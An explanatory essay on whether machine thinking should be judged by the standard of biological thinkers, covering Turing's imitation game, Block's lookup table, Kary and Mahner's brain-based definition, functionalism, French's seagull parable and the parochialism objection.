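# Should machine thinking be judged by the standard of biological thinkers?

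## What does a test for thinking in machines try to find out?

To decide whether a machine can think, philosophers of mind and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) need a standard to judge it by. Thinking is the activity of forming, relating and using ideas, as in reasoning, planning or imagining, though philosophers dispute what it requires. Every undisputed thinker is an animal with a brain. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that a machine thinks only if it shares certain properties with these animals, which is a bio-centric standard. Critics call this standard parochial because it is based on the thinkers people happen to know and may exclude other kinds of minds.

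In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) included a chess problem among his sample questions for a machine. Black has only a king, on its home square. White's king faces it with one empty square between them, White also has a rook in a corner on White's side of the board, and it is White's move. A person solves this by thinking it through and seeing that the white king already guards the three squares in front of the black king, so moving the rook up the edge of the board to the far row gives checkmate. If a computer also finds the move, an observer who has only played against it might say that it thought. Another observer, who has read the program and knows that it tries each legal move until the black king is in check with nowhere to go, might say that it merely searched.

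*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes a 1948 report in which Turing wrote that people's readiness to see intelligence in an object depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the object. One person may call it intelligent while another, who has "found out the rules of its behaviour", does not. The second person's reason is weaker than it looks, because if knowing how a thing works showed that it doesn't think, a complete neuroscience would show that people don't think either.

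Solving harder problems does not settle whether a machine thinks. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text). According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), he chose the approach, after which Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the developers of Lean, the software that checked the roughly 17 million lines of code, declared "full confidence" in the proof. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the mathematician Eugenia Cheng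 compared the feat to flying a helicopter up Everest in the name of mountaineering. Her complaint is that the result isn't mathematics, which is different from saying that Claude did not think, and certifying every step of the proof settles neither question.

### Definitions and tests

The two chess observers may mean different things by "thinking", or they may mean the same thing and disagree about how to detect it. A definition of thinking states what thinking is, while a test is a procedure for finding out whether a particular thing thinks. Chemists distinguish the two. On one common definition, an acid is a substance that gives up protons. Litmus paper turning red is a sign that an acid is present, and people used litmus for centuries before anyone knew about protons.

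Turing hoped for a test that could detect thinking without defining it, much as litmus detects acid. He declined to define "think" because he thought a definition based on the word's normal use would turn the question into one for a Gallup poll. In a 1952 radio discussion quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he said that if he had to define thinking, he could offer little more than "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

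Other writers begin with a definition of thinking and judge machines by it, as James Somers did in a 2025 *New Yorker* essay. According to Newport's summary in *When it Comes to AI*, Somers defines thinking as using a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen, and finds that language models work in a similar way. This result depends on his definition, so someone who believes that thinking also needs a body can accept every fact Somers reports about language models and still reject his conclusion.

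Tests also differ in what their results entitle anyone to conclude. If a test is necessary, everything that thinks will pass it, so a failure rules thinking out. If it is sufficient, only things that think will pass it, so a success proves thinking and a failure proves nothing. Many useful tests are neither, and supply only evidence. How much evidence a pass supplies depends on how much more often thinkers pass than non-thinkers do:

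odds of thinking after a pass = odds before × (share of thinkers that pass ÷ share of non-thinkers that pass)

If nine in ten thinkers pass a test and one in ten non-thinkers do, a pass multiplies the odds that a machine thinks by nine. Someone who had put the chance at 10 per cent should now put it at 50. This calculation requires both pass rates. To measure the rate for thinkers, a researcher must try the test on agreed thinkers, all of which are animals. So the choice of exemplars (agreed cases of a property, which people use to decide what the property is or how to test for it) matters even when nobody claims that only animals can think.

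A test for thinking can wrongly reject a thinker (a false negative) or wrongly accept a non-thinker (a false positive). One false negative refutes the claim that passing the test is necessary for thinking, and one false positive refutes the claim that passing is sufficient. If passing is treated only as evidence of thinking, the test can still be useful despite some errors of both kinds, though they weaken the evidence. Turing's chess problem, taken alone, would be a bad test on both counts, because most people who have never learnt chess would fail it and a device with the one correct move stored in it would pass. People who object to bio-centric standards mainly fear false negatives, while those who defend them tend to worry more about crediting thought to a device that only produces the results of thinking.

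### The imitation game

Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In what most people now call the Turing test, the hidden players are a machine and a human, and the interrogator must say which is the machine.

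The interrogator may raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the player declines, and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. After about 30 seconds the player answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. A player that gave the right total at once would be unlikely to pass for human. Because the players only type, the interrogator can't judge them by looks or voice, and Turing saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in "artificial flesh". His test still requires one likeness to people, the ability to carry on a conversation.

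Turing also saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A man who pretended to be a computer would give himself away at once with slow, inaccurate arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Similarly, a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but do it too differently from a person to pass for one. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that if somebody can nevertheless build a machine that plays the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

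That reply covers only the machines that pass, but the worry is about false negatives, machines that can think but fail the test. A machine that fails may be unable to think, or it may be the kind of unfamiliar thinker Turing had described, and we can't tell which from the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives the example of a machine with moral scruples about lying, which would lose as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine.

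So the game is at most a sufficient test. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, and Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, read Turing this way, as does the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. But Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, wrote in 2020 that failing the test disqualifies an AI system from being intelligent, an inference that Turing's remark rules out.

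Passing the game may not be enough to show that a machine thinks. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every hour-long conversation in which one party's replies all sound sensible. After each question, it finds a stored conversation that starts the same way as the current one and types the next line. The machine would pass a one-hour test, but Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster. The chess observer who had read the program would presumably agree.

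The first of two main replies appeals to size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports McDermott's calculation that a table for a conversation of just 50 exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. McDermott puts more weight on the second reply, that a programmer could produce such a table by mechanically optimising a program that does model a human mind. It would then no longer be obvious that the table lacks whatever the original program had. The appeal to size seems safer because it does not depend on anybody's intuitions about tables, but it rules out only one kind of fake. Other, smaller machines might produce good conversation without thought.

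For that reason it is better to treat the game as evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues is what Turing intended. Success in many long games against skilled interrogators should raise confidence a good deal, while success in one short game against a novice should barely raise it. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber acknowledges the case against the philosophers' doubts, writing that if a machine passed a full-scale test, it would seem "nothing but our orneriness" to deny it intelligence. People still dispute whether any machine has done so. Gonçalves holds that language models now pass, while the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science maintains that no reported trial has met Turing's conditions. The dispute is harder to settle because Turing didn't specify how long a game should last or how many should be played.

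### Four standards

A typed conversation shows what a machine can do. In his notes on Turing's paper, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objects that thinking is an internal state. Anyone who takes this objection seriously will want to look inside the machine, and must then decide what to look for.

Turing advised anyone looking for real similarities between computers and nervous systems to look for "mathematical analogies of function". He argued that their shared use of electricity, which people had made much of, cannot be what matters, because Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, designed in the nineteenth century to run on wheels and cards, would have been a digital computer without it. The philosophical view called functionalism generalises this idea, holding that what makes a state a belief or a plan is what it does, whatever it is made of. The belief that it is raining, for example,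 is a state that wet windows tend to cause and that, together with a wish to stay dry, leads a person to pick up an umbrella. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, whom Proudfoot quotes, held that the patterns that make up thought could exist in "neurons and chips" alike, though Proudfoot denies that Turing shared this theory. Block's table is the stock objection to crude versions of functionalism, which require only the right inputs and outputs. More careful versions also require the right organisation in between.

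With this in hand one can set out four standards, each of which asks a machine for more than the one before:

- human-like behaviour, such as conversation that an interrogator cannot tell from a person's;
- functional properties that thinking animals share, which might include learning from mistakes and anticipating the result of an act before performing it;
- the mechanisms that produce those properties in animals, so that the machine has to do the work in the way a nervous system does it;
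- a living brain.

Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, ranked four tests for thinking by how much they demand of a machine. The first requires it to converse like a pen-pal, the second to do everything a person can do with a body in the world, the third to resemble a person in its internal workings, and the fourth to resemble a person in every observable respect. Harnad added demands because many different inner workings could produce the same conversation, and each further demand leaves fewer candidates. He also thought the last two tests set their demands at an arbitrary level.

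The chess program fares differently under each of the four standards. Judged by its one move, it behaves as a good player would. It has a sort of anticipation, since it tries out moves before it makes one, but it learns nothing from the game, so at best it partly meets the functional standard. It meets the third only if brains find checkmates by running through every legal move, and it fails the fourth however well it plays, because it has no living brain. The order of strictness holds for machines but not for animals, since a dog has a living brain but would lose the imitation game.

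The functional, mechanistic and living-brain standards are all bio-centric, because under each of them a machine thinks only if it has specified properties of biological thinkers. The living-brain standard is also called neurocentric, because it requires a working brain. Human-like behaviour, as Turing used it, is not a bio-centric standard, because he drew no conclusion from a machine's failure to show it. If such behaviour is required for thinking, the standard becomes bio-centric, and also anthropocentric because its only model is human beings.

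The charge of parochialism therefore applies differently to each standard. It has force against the standard of human-like behaviour only when somebody counts failure against the machine. Turing didn't, so his claim survives the cognitive scientist Robert French's complaint that the Turing test detects only a culturally human sort of intelligence. Against the functional standard, the critic has to show that some item on its list belongs to animal life and not to thinking. A defender can then remove that item and keep the rest.

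The demand for animal mechanisms is more open to objection, since a functionalist will ask why it should matter how a machine learns or anticipates, as long as it does. The neurocentric standard rejects every machine without a living brain, whatever it can do, even one that matched a human brain function for function. Its defenders need an argument that living tissue contributes something to thinking that no other material could.

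## Why take brains and animals as the standard?

Kary and Mahner, in *How Would You Know if You Synthesized a Thinking Thing?* (2002), defend the neurocentric standard, under which only a working brain thinks. They point out that people assume things without brains don't think, and so eat omelettes and delete computer programs without worrying. They argue that if functionalism is true, this confidence is unjustified, because the chemical changes in a cooking omelette might happen to follow the pattern that makes up thought. They don't treat this as a refutation, since committed functionalists accept such consequences. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist who later abandoned the view, wrote that people could be made of Swiss cheese "and it wouldn't matter".

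Functionalists can explain why an omelette doesn't count as a thinker. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, holds that a physical system runs a program only if each of its possible states, including those that never occur, would reliably cause the right next state. A program with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values, has 10^1000 overall states. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary object meets all the resulting conditions at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000). He admits that nobody can rule out endless hidden structure inside every proton, but thinks that anyone who appeals to it needs a remarkably strong argument. The case for taking brains as the standard therefore has to rest on something other than the omelette objection.

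Kary and Mahner's main argument is about definitions. It runs through several sections of their paper, and they never state the last premise in so many words. In order, the premises are:

1. A criterion for deciding whether a thing does something should rest on a definition that has a place in a well-confirmed scientific theory.
2. An activity is what a thing does in itself, whereas many different things may accomplish the same task.
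3. Thinking is an activity.
4. Its only known cases are processes in the brains of higher vertebrates and perhaps of some other animals, such as octopuses.
5. A definition that covers anything else is ad hoc unless its proponents find a characteristic that the new cases share with the known ones, and prove that this characteristic alone is essential.
6. Nobody has done so for thinking.

They conclude that people will have synthesised a thinking thing when they have synthesised a working brain.

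Kary and Mahner dislike Turing's imitation game because they want a theory, and the game hides the machine when a scientist would want to look inside it. A theory also helps when behaviour doesn't show whether someone is thinking. A person with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis may be too paralysed to show any intelligent behaviour, yet still think. As Kary and Mahner describe it, the disease attacks the motor neurons, which control movement, but spares the cerebral cortex, so a definition in terms of the brain explains why the person can still think.

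Kary and Mahner define a thing's activities as its own changes of state. Its role in a larger process is its effects on the other things involved, and a task is a role that somebody designed it to have, though they often use "role" and "task" interchangeably. The heart's rhythmic contracting is an activity, while pumping blood and making sounds are two of its roles. They class thinking as an activity and computation as a role, because the changes in a calculating device amount to arithmetic only when people read its tokens as numbers. On this view, a machine that does what people do by thinking has taken over a task, as an abacus does, and need not think. Kary and Mahner expect machines to take over more such tasks, and suggest renaming the reasonable part of AI "Substitute or Simulated Intelligence".

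### Memory, digestion and wheels

They don't restrict every mental word to brains. For memory they propose, as a first attempt, that a thing remembers a fact if the fact has left an identifiable trace on it. By this definition blackboards, metals and computer disks all have memory, and people have rather poor memory because unrelated events keep altering what they remember. The definition covers so much because it specifies no common mechanism, and for the same reason studying a blackboard may teach us nothing about a disk or a brain. The example supports the view that a definition by role can apply widely and still leave out most of what a scientist wants to know. It also shows that a computer's having "memory" is no reason to think it remembers as a person does.

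Kary and Mahner define digestion more narrowly, as breaking something down chemically and storing the energy released in the bonds of other molecules. Many chemical factories do this, and breweries do it in a semi-artificial way. A computer running an excellent model of a stomach does not, because almost no chemistry happens inside it. The definition therefore separates artificial digestion from simulated digestion, and they want to make the same distinction for thought. They add that nobody could have written this definition of digestion before chemists had the concepts of molecular bonds and chemical energy, although people had talked about the subject for thousands of years. This supports their advice to study an organ before defining what it does, but it doesn't support a rule that only animals digest, because factories meet the resulting definition.

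Kary and Mahner infer from the wheel that the more complex and specialised a function is, the more it depends on particular materials. Almost anything round can roll, even a blob of liquid for a short distance. But a wheel also needs a hub and an axle, so it must be solid, and in a simple pushcart the friction between rim and ground must always exceed the friction between hub and axle. Similarly, a good lens needs small molecules, which leaves two or three candidate materials, and only glass has everything else a practical lens requires. Nervous tissue does far more than a lens, so they expect engineers to find substitutes for a few of its minor jobs at most.

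They call this a rule of thumb, and it concerns what people can build. A wheelwright can use only a few materials, but the definition of a wheel doesn't mention oak or steel. Likewise, even if no material except neurons could ever produce thinking, a definition of thinking could leave neurons out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he held that programming is "precisely what could give something a mind", but thought it "empirically unlikely" that the right sorts of programs can run on anything except organic brains.

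### A simulated fire and a simulated sum

Kary and Mahner's most direct argument against thinking computers is that modelling what a thing does is not the same as being that thing. A computer model of a fire is not hot, and Kepler did not become a solar system by modelling the motions of the planets. In the same way, they argue, a computer that modelled a person well enough to predict everything he would ever do, and to stand in for him at any cocktail party, would still have no thoughts.

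Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, argues that such a model lacks the physical dynamics of the thing it models. A computer that simulates the solar system is a physical object, but the equations that describe its hardware are not those of orbiting planets. The computer matches the planets only in that people can interpret its symbols as standing for them, just as x² + y² = r² describes a circle without being round. Similarly, a simulated heart cannot pump real blood as a synthetic heart does. In Harnad's view, nobody mistakes simulated planets for real ones because anyone can see that nothing in the computer is in orbit. But thinking is visible only to the thinker, so an observer would not notice if it were missing.

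Functionalists reply that simulating some things produces the real thing. A simulated calculation is a calculation, because a program that imitates an adding machine step by step arrives at the real sum. In the 1980s, the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that a simulation of a problem does not solve it, just as a simulated hurricane does not blow down trees. Another philosopher, William Rapaport, answered that simulated solutions do solve the original problems. Kary and Mahner think both men were arguing about the wrong subject, because problems and solutions are abstract, and a computer's output counts as a solution for the people who can read it. They hold that success with sums has no bearing on thinking, because thinking, like burning, is something that a material thing does.

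Chalmers sorts the cases by whether a property is an organisational invariant, meaning that a system keeps it through every change that preserves the pattern in which the system's parts affect one another. Flying is not one, because an aeroplane on the ground can have the same internal pattern as one in the air. Nor is digestion, since metal parts could copy the pattern of interactions in a gut without breaking down any food. A well-designed simulation reproduces the pattern through real causes and effects in its own hardware, so it has all the organisational invariants of the original but may lack its other properties. Chalmers therefore agrees with Kary and Mahner about digestion, hurricanes and heat, but disagrees about most mental properties, which he takes to be organisational invariants.

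So the fire example refutes the view that every accurate simulation is as good as the original, but it can't show whether thinking resembles heat or addition. Barry McMullin, whom Kary and Mahner quote, had made this complaint about the philosopher John Searle's analogy of a simulated rainstorm that leaves everyone dry. McMullin wrote that the analogy only begins to make sense if we already accept that minds are like rainstorms. Kary and Mahner answer that he should have compared brains with rainclouds, since both consist of specific components, and that the way forward is to find out what brains do that computers don't. That is good advice for research, but it doesn't answer McMullin's objection, because everyone already agrees that brains consist of particular materials and the disagreement is about whether thinking requires them.

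### Is thinking an activity?

Kary and Mahner have two reasons for calling thinking an activity. First, as materialists, they hold that only things change, so thinking must be a change in some thing, and that thing is the brain. Second, they find no larger cognitive process in which thinking could have a role. Remembering has a role in thinking, but thinking could have a role in some further kind of thought only if there were an immaterial mind behind the brain.

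The search for a larger process stops too early. In the digestion example, the larger process is metabolism, which is not more digestion, so the larger process that contains thinking need not be more thinking. An animal's thinking affects what it does next, and functionalists use effects like this to define mental states. Chalmers follows the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis, who defined states such as belief by their place in a whole system of causes and effects. If this view is right, two things with the same pattern of causes and effects have the same beliefs, except where those beliefs depend on their surroundings.

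Kary and Mahner object that such definitions are circular, because they explain each mental state by other mental states without saying what a mental state is. Defining the states one at a time does carry this risk, but Lewis defined them all together, by a pattern that runs from the effects of the surroundings on a creature to its behaviour. Both ends of the pattern can be described without mental vocabulary. Kary and Mahner also object that states don't cause anything, because only things act. A functionalist can answer this by rewording the theory to refer to things in those states.

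They infer too much from calling thinking an activity. Rolling is an activity by their definition, since it is a change in the state of the thing that rolls, and they accept that anything round can roll. One of their examples of an activity is thermonuclear fusion in the sun, but physicists also produce fusion in reactors. So someone could agree that thinking is an activity of brains and still ask what else thinks. Their materialism doesn't answer that question, because a computer is as material as a brain.

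Kary and Mahner are still right that a device such as an abacus can do a job that people do by thinking without thinking itself. Functionalists who demand the right inner organisation, as well as the right outputs, agree. The two sides disagree about how much of the brain's detail a thinking machine would need. Kary and Mahner write that nearly a century ago, one might reasonably have taken neurons for electrical relays and expected a copy of their firing pattern to think. Researchers have since connected learning with the growth of new nerve cells and of dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals, and schizophrenia with the release and uptake of chemical messengers. These findings are good evidence that human thinking involves more than firing. Chalmers can accept them all, because he holds that the chemistry matters to the extent that it determines how the parts of the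 brain affect one another. A machine would then have to reproduce those effects, which is demanding, and his argument gives no reason to think that a chess program that runs through every legal move meets this condition.

### From known cases to a definition

Even if thinking is an activity and nobody knows of a case outside brains, it doesn't follow that brains belong in its definition. Kary and Mahner defend that further step by objecting that wider definitions are ad hoc and create minds "by decree". The objection has some force, since without any restriction people could make a machine count as thinking just by redefining the word. James Somers, for example, proposes that thinking is the use of a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen. To satisfy Kary and Mahner, he would have to show that all thinking animals use such a model and that nothing else about their thinking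 is essential to it.

Kary and Mahner's own definition does not meet this demand. Brains also regulate breathing, and they keep working through dreamless sleep, so defining thinking as what brains do is too broad. To narrow the definition, neuroscientists have to match brain processes with reasoning or learning that they have already identified in some other way, usually from what people say and do. Kary and Mahner rely on such matches when they connect learning with the growth of dendrites. They could fairly reply that all inquiry starts from rough background ideas and improves on them. But neuroscientists start from a rough idea of thinking that doesn't involve neurons, and other people may start from it too.

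They use the history of tools to explain why memory has a wide definition and thinking does not. People have used memory aids for thousands of years, and so learned to see remembering as something that things other than brains could do. Aids to thinking, such as diagrams and abacuses, let people manipulate symbols that stand for ideas. But no aid, they wrote in 2002, helps anyone to form a radically new idea or to judge which problems are worth solving, so we have no example outside the brain to generalise from. If the obstacle to a wider definition is a shortage of inventions, however, a new invention could remove it, and the shortage tells us little about what thinking is.

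Functionalists also have a candidate for the shared characteristic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Pinker located the brain's causal powers in its "patterns of interconnectivity". Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that give the same outputs for the same inputs. The pattern of causes and effects would never change, so any property that consists in having that pattern would remain. (To show that conscious experience would remain too, he needs a further argument, which Harnad rejects.) This won't persuade Kary and Mahner, who deny that thinking consists in a pattern and doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Functionalists have therefore offered more than a decree, but not the proof that Kary and Mahner ask for.

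The lack of proof is a reason for caution, so someone who accepts the ad hoc charge may say that nobody is yet entitled to call a machine a thinker. Kary and Mahner make the stronger claim that machines without brains don't think. To support it, they would need to show that no wider definition could succeed.

### A weaker standard

Their own account of definition allows a less strict standard. A definition, they write, "begins and ends life as a hypothesis", and researchers may widen, narrow or drop it, as chemists did several times with acids. The ad hoc charge also does not apply to anyone who can show what new cases share with old ones and why that is essential. Together, these points allow a standard on which a machine thinks only if it has the properties that research on thinking animals shows to be essential to their thinking. Researchers would still begin with brains, but would include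 them in the definition only if the evidence required it.

Kary and Mahner come close to this standard when they discuss artificial brains. They write that with enough luck, ingenuity and funding, people might "fantastically" make a brain out of eggs, or of silicon and copper. They insist that this would not make functionalism any truer, because thought would still be a property of the things organised in that way. But a piece of silicon would have neither the cells nor the chemistry of an ordinary brain, so it could count as a working brain only because of what it did. If they would accept it as one, their standard does not strictly require living tissue, and they need to explain which of the brain's activities a replacement must reproduce.

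Harnad relaxes the requirement further. His case against thinking computers rests on what he calls "dynamism", the idea that some physical properties beyond computation may be essential to thinking, though not necessarily the brain's own. It does not depend on "neuralism", his name for the hypothesis that, for instance, biochemical properties are essential. A synthetic device might have the required properties, as a synthetic heart has those needed to pump, but a simulation would not. Dynamism does not specify any property of animals, so it becomes a bio-centric standard only if someone derives the required properties from animals.

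A weaker standard doesn't give the quick verdicts that Kary and Mahner value. Under their standard, an omelette and a human-looking robot with a computer chip for a brain both fail immediately because they have no neurons. Under the weaker one, the omelette still fails on any plausible list of requirements, but the robot's case stays open until researchers know which properties of brains thinking depends on. Kary and Mahner would probably say that waiting is pointless because no other material will turn out to have those properties. They may be right, but that would be a reason to expect machines to fail the weaker standard, not to replace it with the stricter one.

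## Why is a standard drawn from known thinkers called parochial?

Critics object to Kary and Mahner's standard because a robot's lack of neurons may show only that it is not an animal. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) illustrates the problem with a parable about flight, which French aimed at Turing's imitation game.

### The seagull test

On a large Nordic island where the only flying animal people know is the seagull, two philosophers try to define flying. One suggests that it means moving through the air, and the other throws a pebble into the sea to show that this isn't enough. They also reject staying up for a certain time, because clouds, smoke and balloons do that, and having wings and feathers, because penguins have both but can't fly. They give up on a definition and, having read Turing, devise a test. They track a real seagull on one radar screen and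 the supposed flying machine on another. They may run any experiment they like, provided that they watch only the screens. If they can never tell which is which, they certify that the machine flies.

Bullets, soap bubbles and snowballs rightly fail the seagull test, but so do helicopters, jet aeroplanes, bats, beetles, albatrosses and hummingbirds. French suspects that even seagulls from elsewhere might fail. An inventor could protest that dipping in the air as a gull does has nothing to do with flying. The philosophers would answer that they want to be certain that anything that passes can fly, and that they draw no conclusion about a machine that fails. So although they make no false claim about aeroplanes, they never learn that aeroplanes fly. French concludes that they have tested for flight "as practiced by a Nordic seagull", and that the Turing test likewise detects only human-like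 intelligence.

French accepts Turing's claim that a machine that passed the imitation game would be intelligent. But he considers the game nearly useless as a test, because he thinks nothing could pass without having experienced the world as people do. The game also gives only a pass or a fail, although intelligence comes in degrees. French considers dogs more intelligent than sparrows, and sparrows more intelligent than spiders, but all three would fail.

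### Subcognitive questions

French devised what he called subcognitive questions to show how much the game depends on having lived a human life. The questions reveal unconscious associations between a person's concepts. The interrogator first asks them to a sample of people from the same culture as the human player. She then asks both players the same questions during the game, and picks the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average as the human. In one version, she measures how quickly each player recognises words, since people recognise "butter" sooner if they have just seen "bread".

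In another version the players rate invented names from 0 to 10. French thinks "Flugly" would be quite a plausible name for a child's teddy bear, because it calls up "snugly" and "cuddly", and the "ugly" in it makes the bear more endearing. It would be a hopeless surname for a glamorous film star. A machine can't look the word up, and a programmer can't list the associations of every word an interrogator might invent. French infers that a machine would need associations like ours and could get them only by living as we do.

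Banning such questions would not help, because ordinary questions draw on the same associations. "Rate dry leaves as hiding places" uses only everyday words. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but most people can picture children burrowing into a heap of them, and French would rate the leaves about 4 out of 10. French also imagines someone exactly like us except for having eyes on the knees. Cycling, crawling and wearing long trousers would be different for that person, and their answers would eventually show it, though nobody thinks that the position of the eyes matters to intelligence. *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) repeats the claim that typed questions can detect physical differences between the players. If that is right, Turing's decision to hide the players did not stop their bodies from affecting the game.

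French argues convincingly that a player needs human associations to pass, but less convincingly that only a human life can supply them. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer without a body could answer questions that depend on these associations. People reveal many of their associations in what they write, and a language model learns from far more writing than any programmer could work through by hand. But French's complaint still holds, because a machine that learnt to rate "Flugly" from human writing would be borrowing human associations, and a thinker that had never come across any human writing would fail.

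The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford took up the complaint in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), calling the perspective of the imitation game "parochial, one might even say arrogant". They wrote that a dog would never win the game, although there seems to be no doubt that dogs have cognition. They also objected that the game rewards deception. The winner of the Loebner competition, a contest based on Turing's game, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and corrected it at human typing speed. Some judges there took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed paragraphs, so even human beings can wrongly fail the test.

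Hayes and Ford, like French, compare thinking with flight. Early inventors put beaks on their flying machines, and as late as 1911 a textbook on aeroplane design included a flapping wing. Hayes and Ford think this was sensible at first, because people who knew almost nothing about flight could learn what mattered by copying as much of a bird as possible. But progress came when the Wright brothers and others treated problems such as lift and stability separately, solving each by any means they could. Engineers discovered the aerofoil through experiments with artificial flyers, and only then recognised a gull's wing as one.

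They mainly object to using the imitation game as a goal for AI research, but a poor goal might still be a sound test. The dog's failure is a problem for the test only if failing counts as evidence that the dog doesn't think, and Turing did not treat failure that way.

### Chauvinism and liberalism

A standard could avoid these problems by leaving out conversation and describing in general terms how a mind works. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block argues that any such functional description will be either too narrow or too broad. He calls a theory chauvinist if it denies mental states to things that have them, and liberal if it grants them to things that don't. A test based on a chauvinist theory produces false negatives, and one based on a liberal theory produces false positives.

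To illustrate chauvinism, Block supposes that functionalists base their description of mental states on the scientific psychology of human beings. He then imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, watch their films and read their philosophy journals, and find that they differ from us about as much as we differ from one another. Psychologists from the two planets later discover that the underlying processes are very different. One species might store a great deal in memory where the other works things out afresh, or might reason from a few axioms with many rules where the other uses many axioms and few rules. On the human-based description, the Martians have no beliefs. Block admits that some versions of the story would leave open whether Martians think, but he thinks that in many others it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they do.

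Functionalists can count the Martians as having minds by loosening their description of a mind so that it specifies only a pattern of inputs, internal states and outputs, whatever these happen to be. Block then imagines a rich sheikh who gains control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its financial system so that certain economic quantities, however artificial, affect one another in the same pattern as his own mental states. On the loose description, the economy now has a mind like his. Block takes it as given that Bolivia's economy could not have mental states, so he rejects the description as far too liberal.

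Block doubts that functionalists can find anything in between. If they describe outputs as movements of arms and legs, they exclude snake-like thinkers, and if they describe them as nerve impulses, they exclude everything without nerves. He also imagines a badly burned patient who communicates through the electrical activity of her brain, with an exciting thought for a dot in Morse code and a dull one for a dash, which makes her brain part of her output device. Functionalists say that no physical description fits the internal states of all possible minds, so by their own argument none fits the outputs of all possible minds either. Block says that functionalists now have to sketch a description that would work, though he doesn't claim to have refuted functionalism.

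The Martian half of the dilemma has better support than the Bolivian half. In the Martian story we have years of conversation and shared science as evidence, whereas the verdict on Bolivia relies on intuition about a system nobody has ever seen. Block says elsewhere in the paper that appeals to intuition about what has a mind are "especially suspicious". A functionalist could answer that an economy that reproduced every state of a person's mind would be so unlike any existing economy that we have no reliable intuition about it. The charge of liberalism is also weaker for thinking than for feeling. Block accepts that a system that shared the whole of human psychology would have at least the mental states that psychology explains, such as belief and memory, and his remaining doubt is about sensations.

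### The objection in full

With these examples, critics can state the parochialism objection as an argument:

1. A bio-centric standard requires a machine to have a certain property because known thinkers have it.
2. Known thinkers may share a property for reasons unconnected with thinking, such as common ancestry.
3. Something could think without the property that the standard requires.
4. If something could think without a property, the property is not necessary for thinking.

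They conclude that a machine's lack of the property does not prove that it doesn't think.

This conclusion applies only to things that fail the standard. Anything that moves exactly as a seagull does can fly, however many other kinds of flyer there are. Similarly, if Kary and Mahner are right that a working brain thinks, then a working brain built by engineers would think too, even if other things can think without one. The objection therefore refutes the claim that a property is necessary for thinking, but not the claim that it is sufficient. French said Turing's test is so hard that researchers learn almost nothing from using it, but a sufficient test can have that flaw without ever giving a wrong answer.

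The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which the second doesn't prove. Known thinkers may share a property by accident or because thinking requires it. Readers of French's parable already know that aeroplanes fly, but an islander who had never seen one would need an argument to believe it. There is no agreed example of a thinker without a brain, so critics of the neurocentric standard also need an argument.

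One argument comes from functionalism, which allows silicon-based Martians or inorganic androids to have mental states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If functionalism is right, the thinkers this standard excludes are possible. But Kary and Mahner reject functionalism, so this argument can't persuade them until that dispute is settled.

Block opposes functionalism, and his Martian example does not depend on it. But he describes the Martians from the start as creatures who write novels and do science, and describing such creatures doesn't make them possible. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine a candle burning for a week in a small sealed jar. Block also describes the differences between humans and Martians as alternative ways to design a brain. His example is therefore a good reason to doubt that thinkers must share human psychology, but not that they must have brains.

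Critics don't need the third premise if they make a weaker claim, which is that until somebody shows that a property is essential to thinking, nobody should treat its absence as proof that a machine doesn't think. This claim leaves open whether a machine without the property thinks.

### From humans to all thinking animals

Much of the complaint against the imitation game disappears if the standard covers all thinking animals. Dogs no longer fail, and knowing what to call a teddy bear no longer matters. Comparing species removes any requirement that some thinking animal doesn't meet, such as speech or, if octopuses and bees think, a brain built like a mammal's. Islanders who discovered bats and beetles would likewise stop requiring feathers and beaks for flight.

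Even if the islanders knew every flying animal, they would still have trouble with aeroplanes, because every animal that flies under its own power flaps its wings. Adding examples to a standard removes a shared property from it only if some of the new examples lack that property. All the animals that people credit with thought have nerve cells, need food and descend from a common ancestor, so comparing them can't show which of these traits, if any, matters to thinking. A standard drawn from all these animals is less parochial than one drawn from humans alone, but the objection still applies to whatever the animals have in common.

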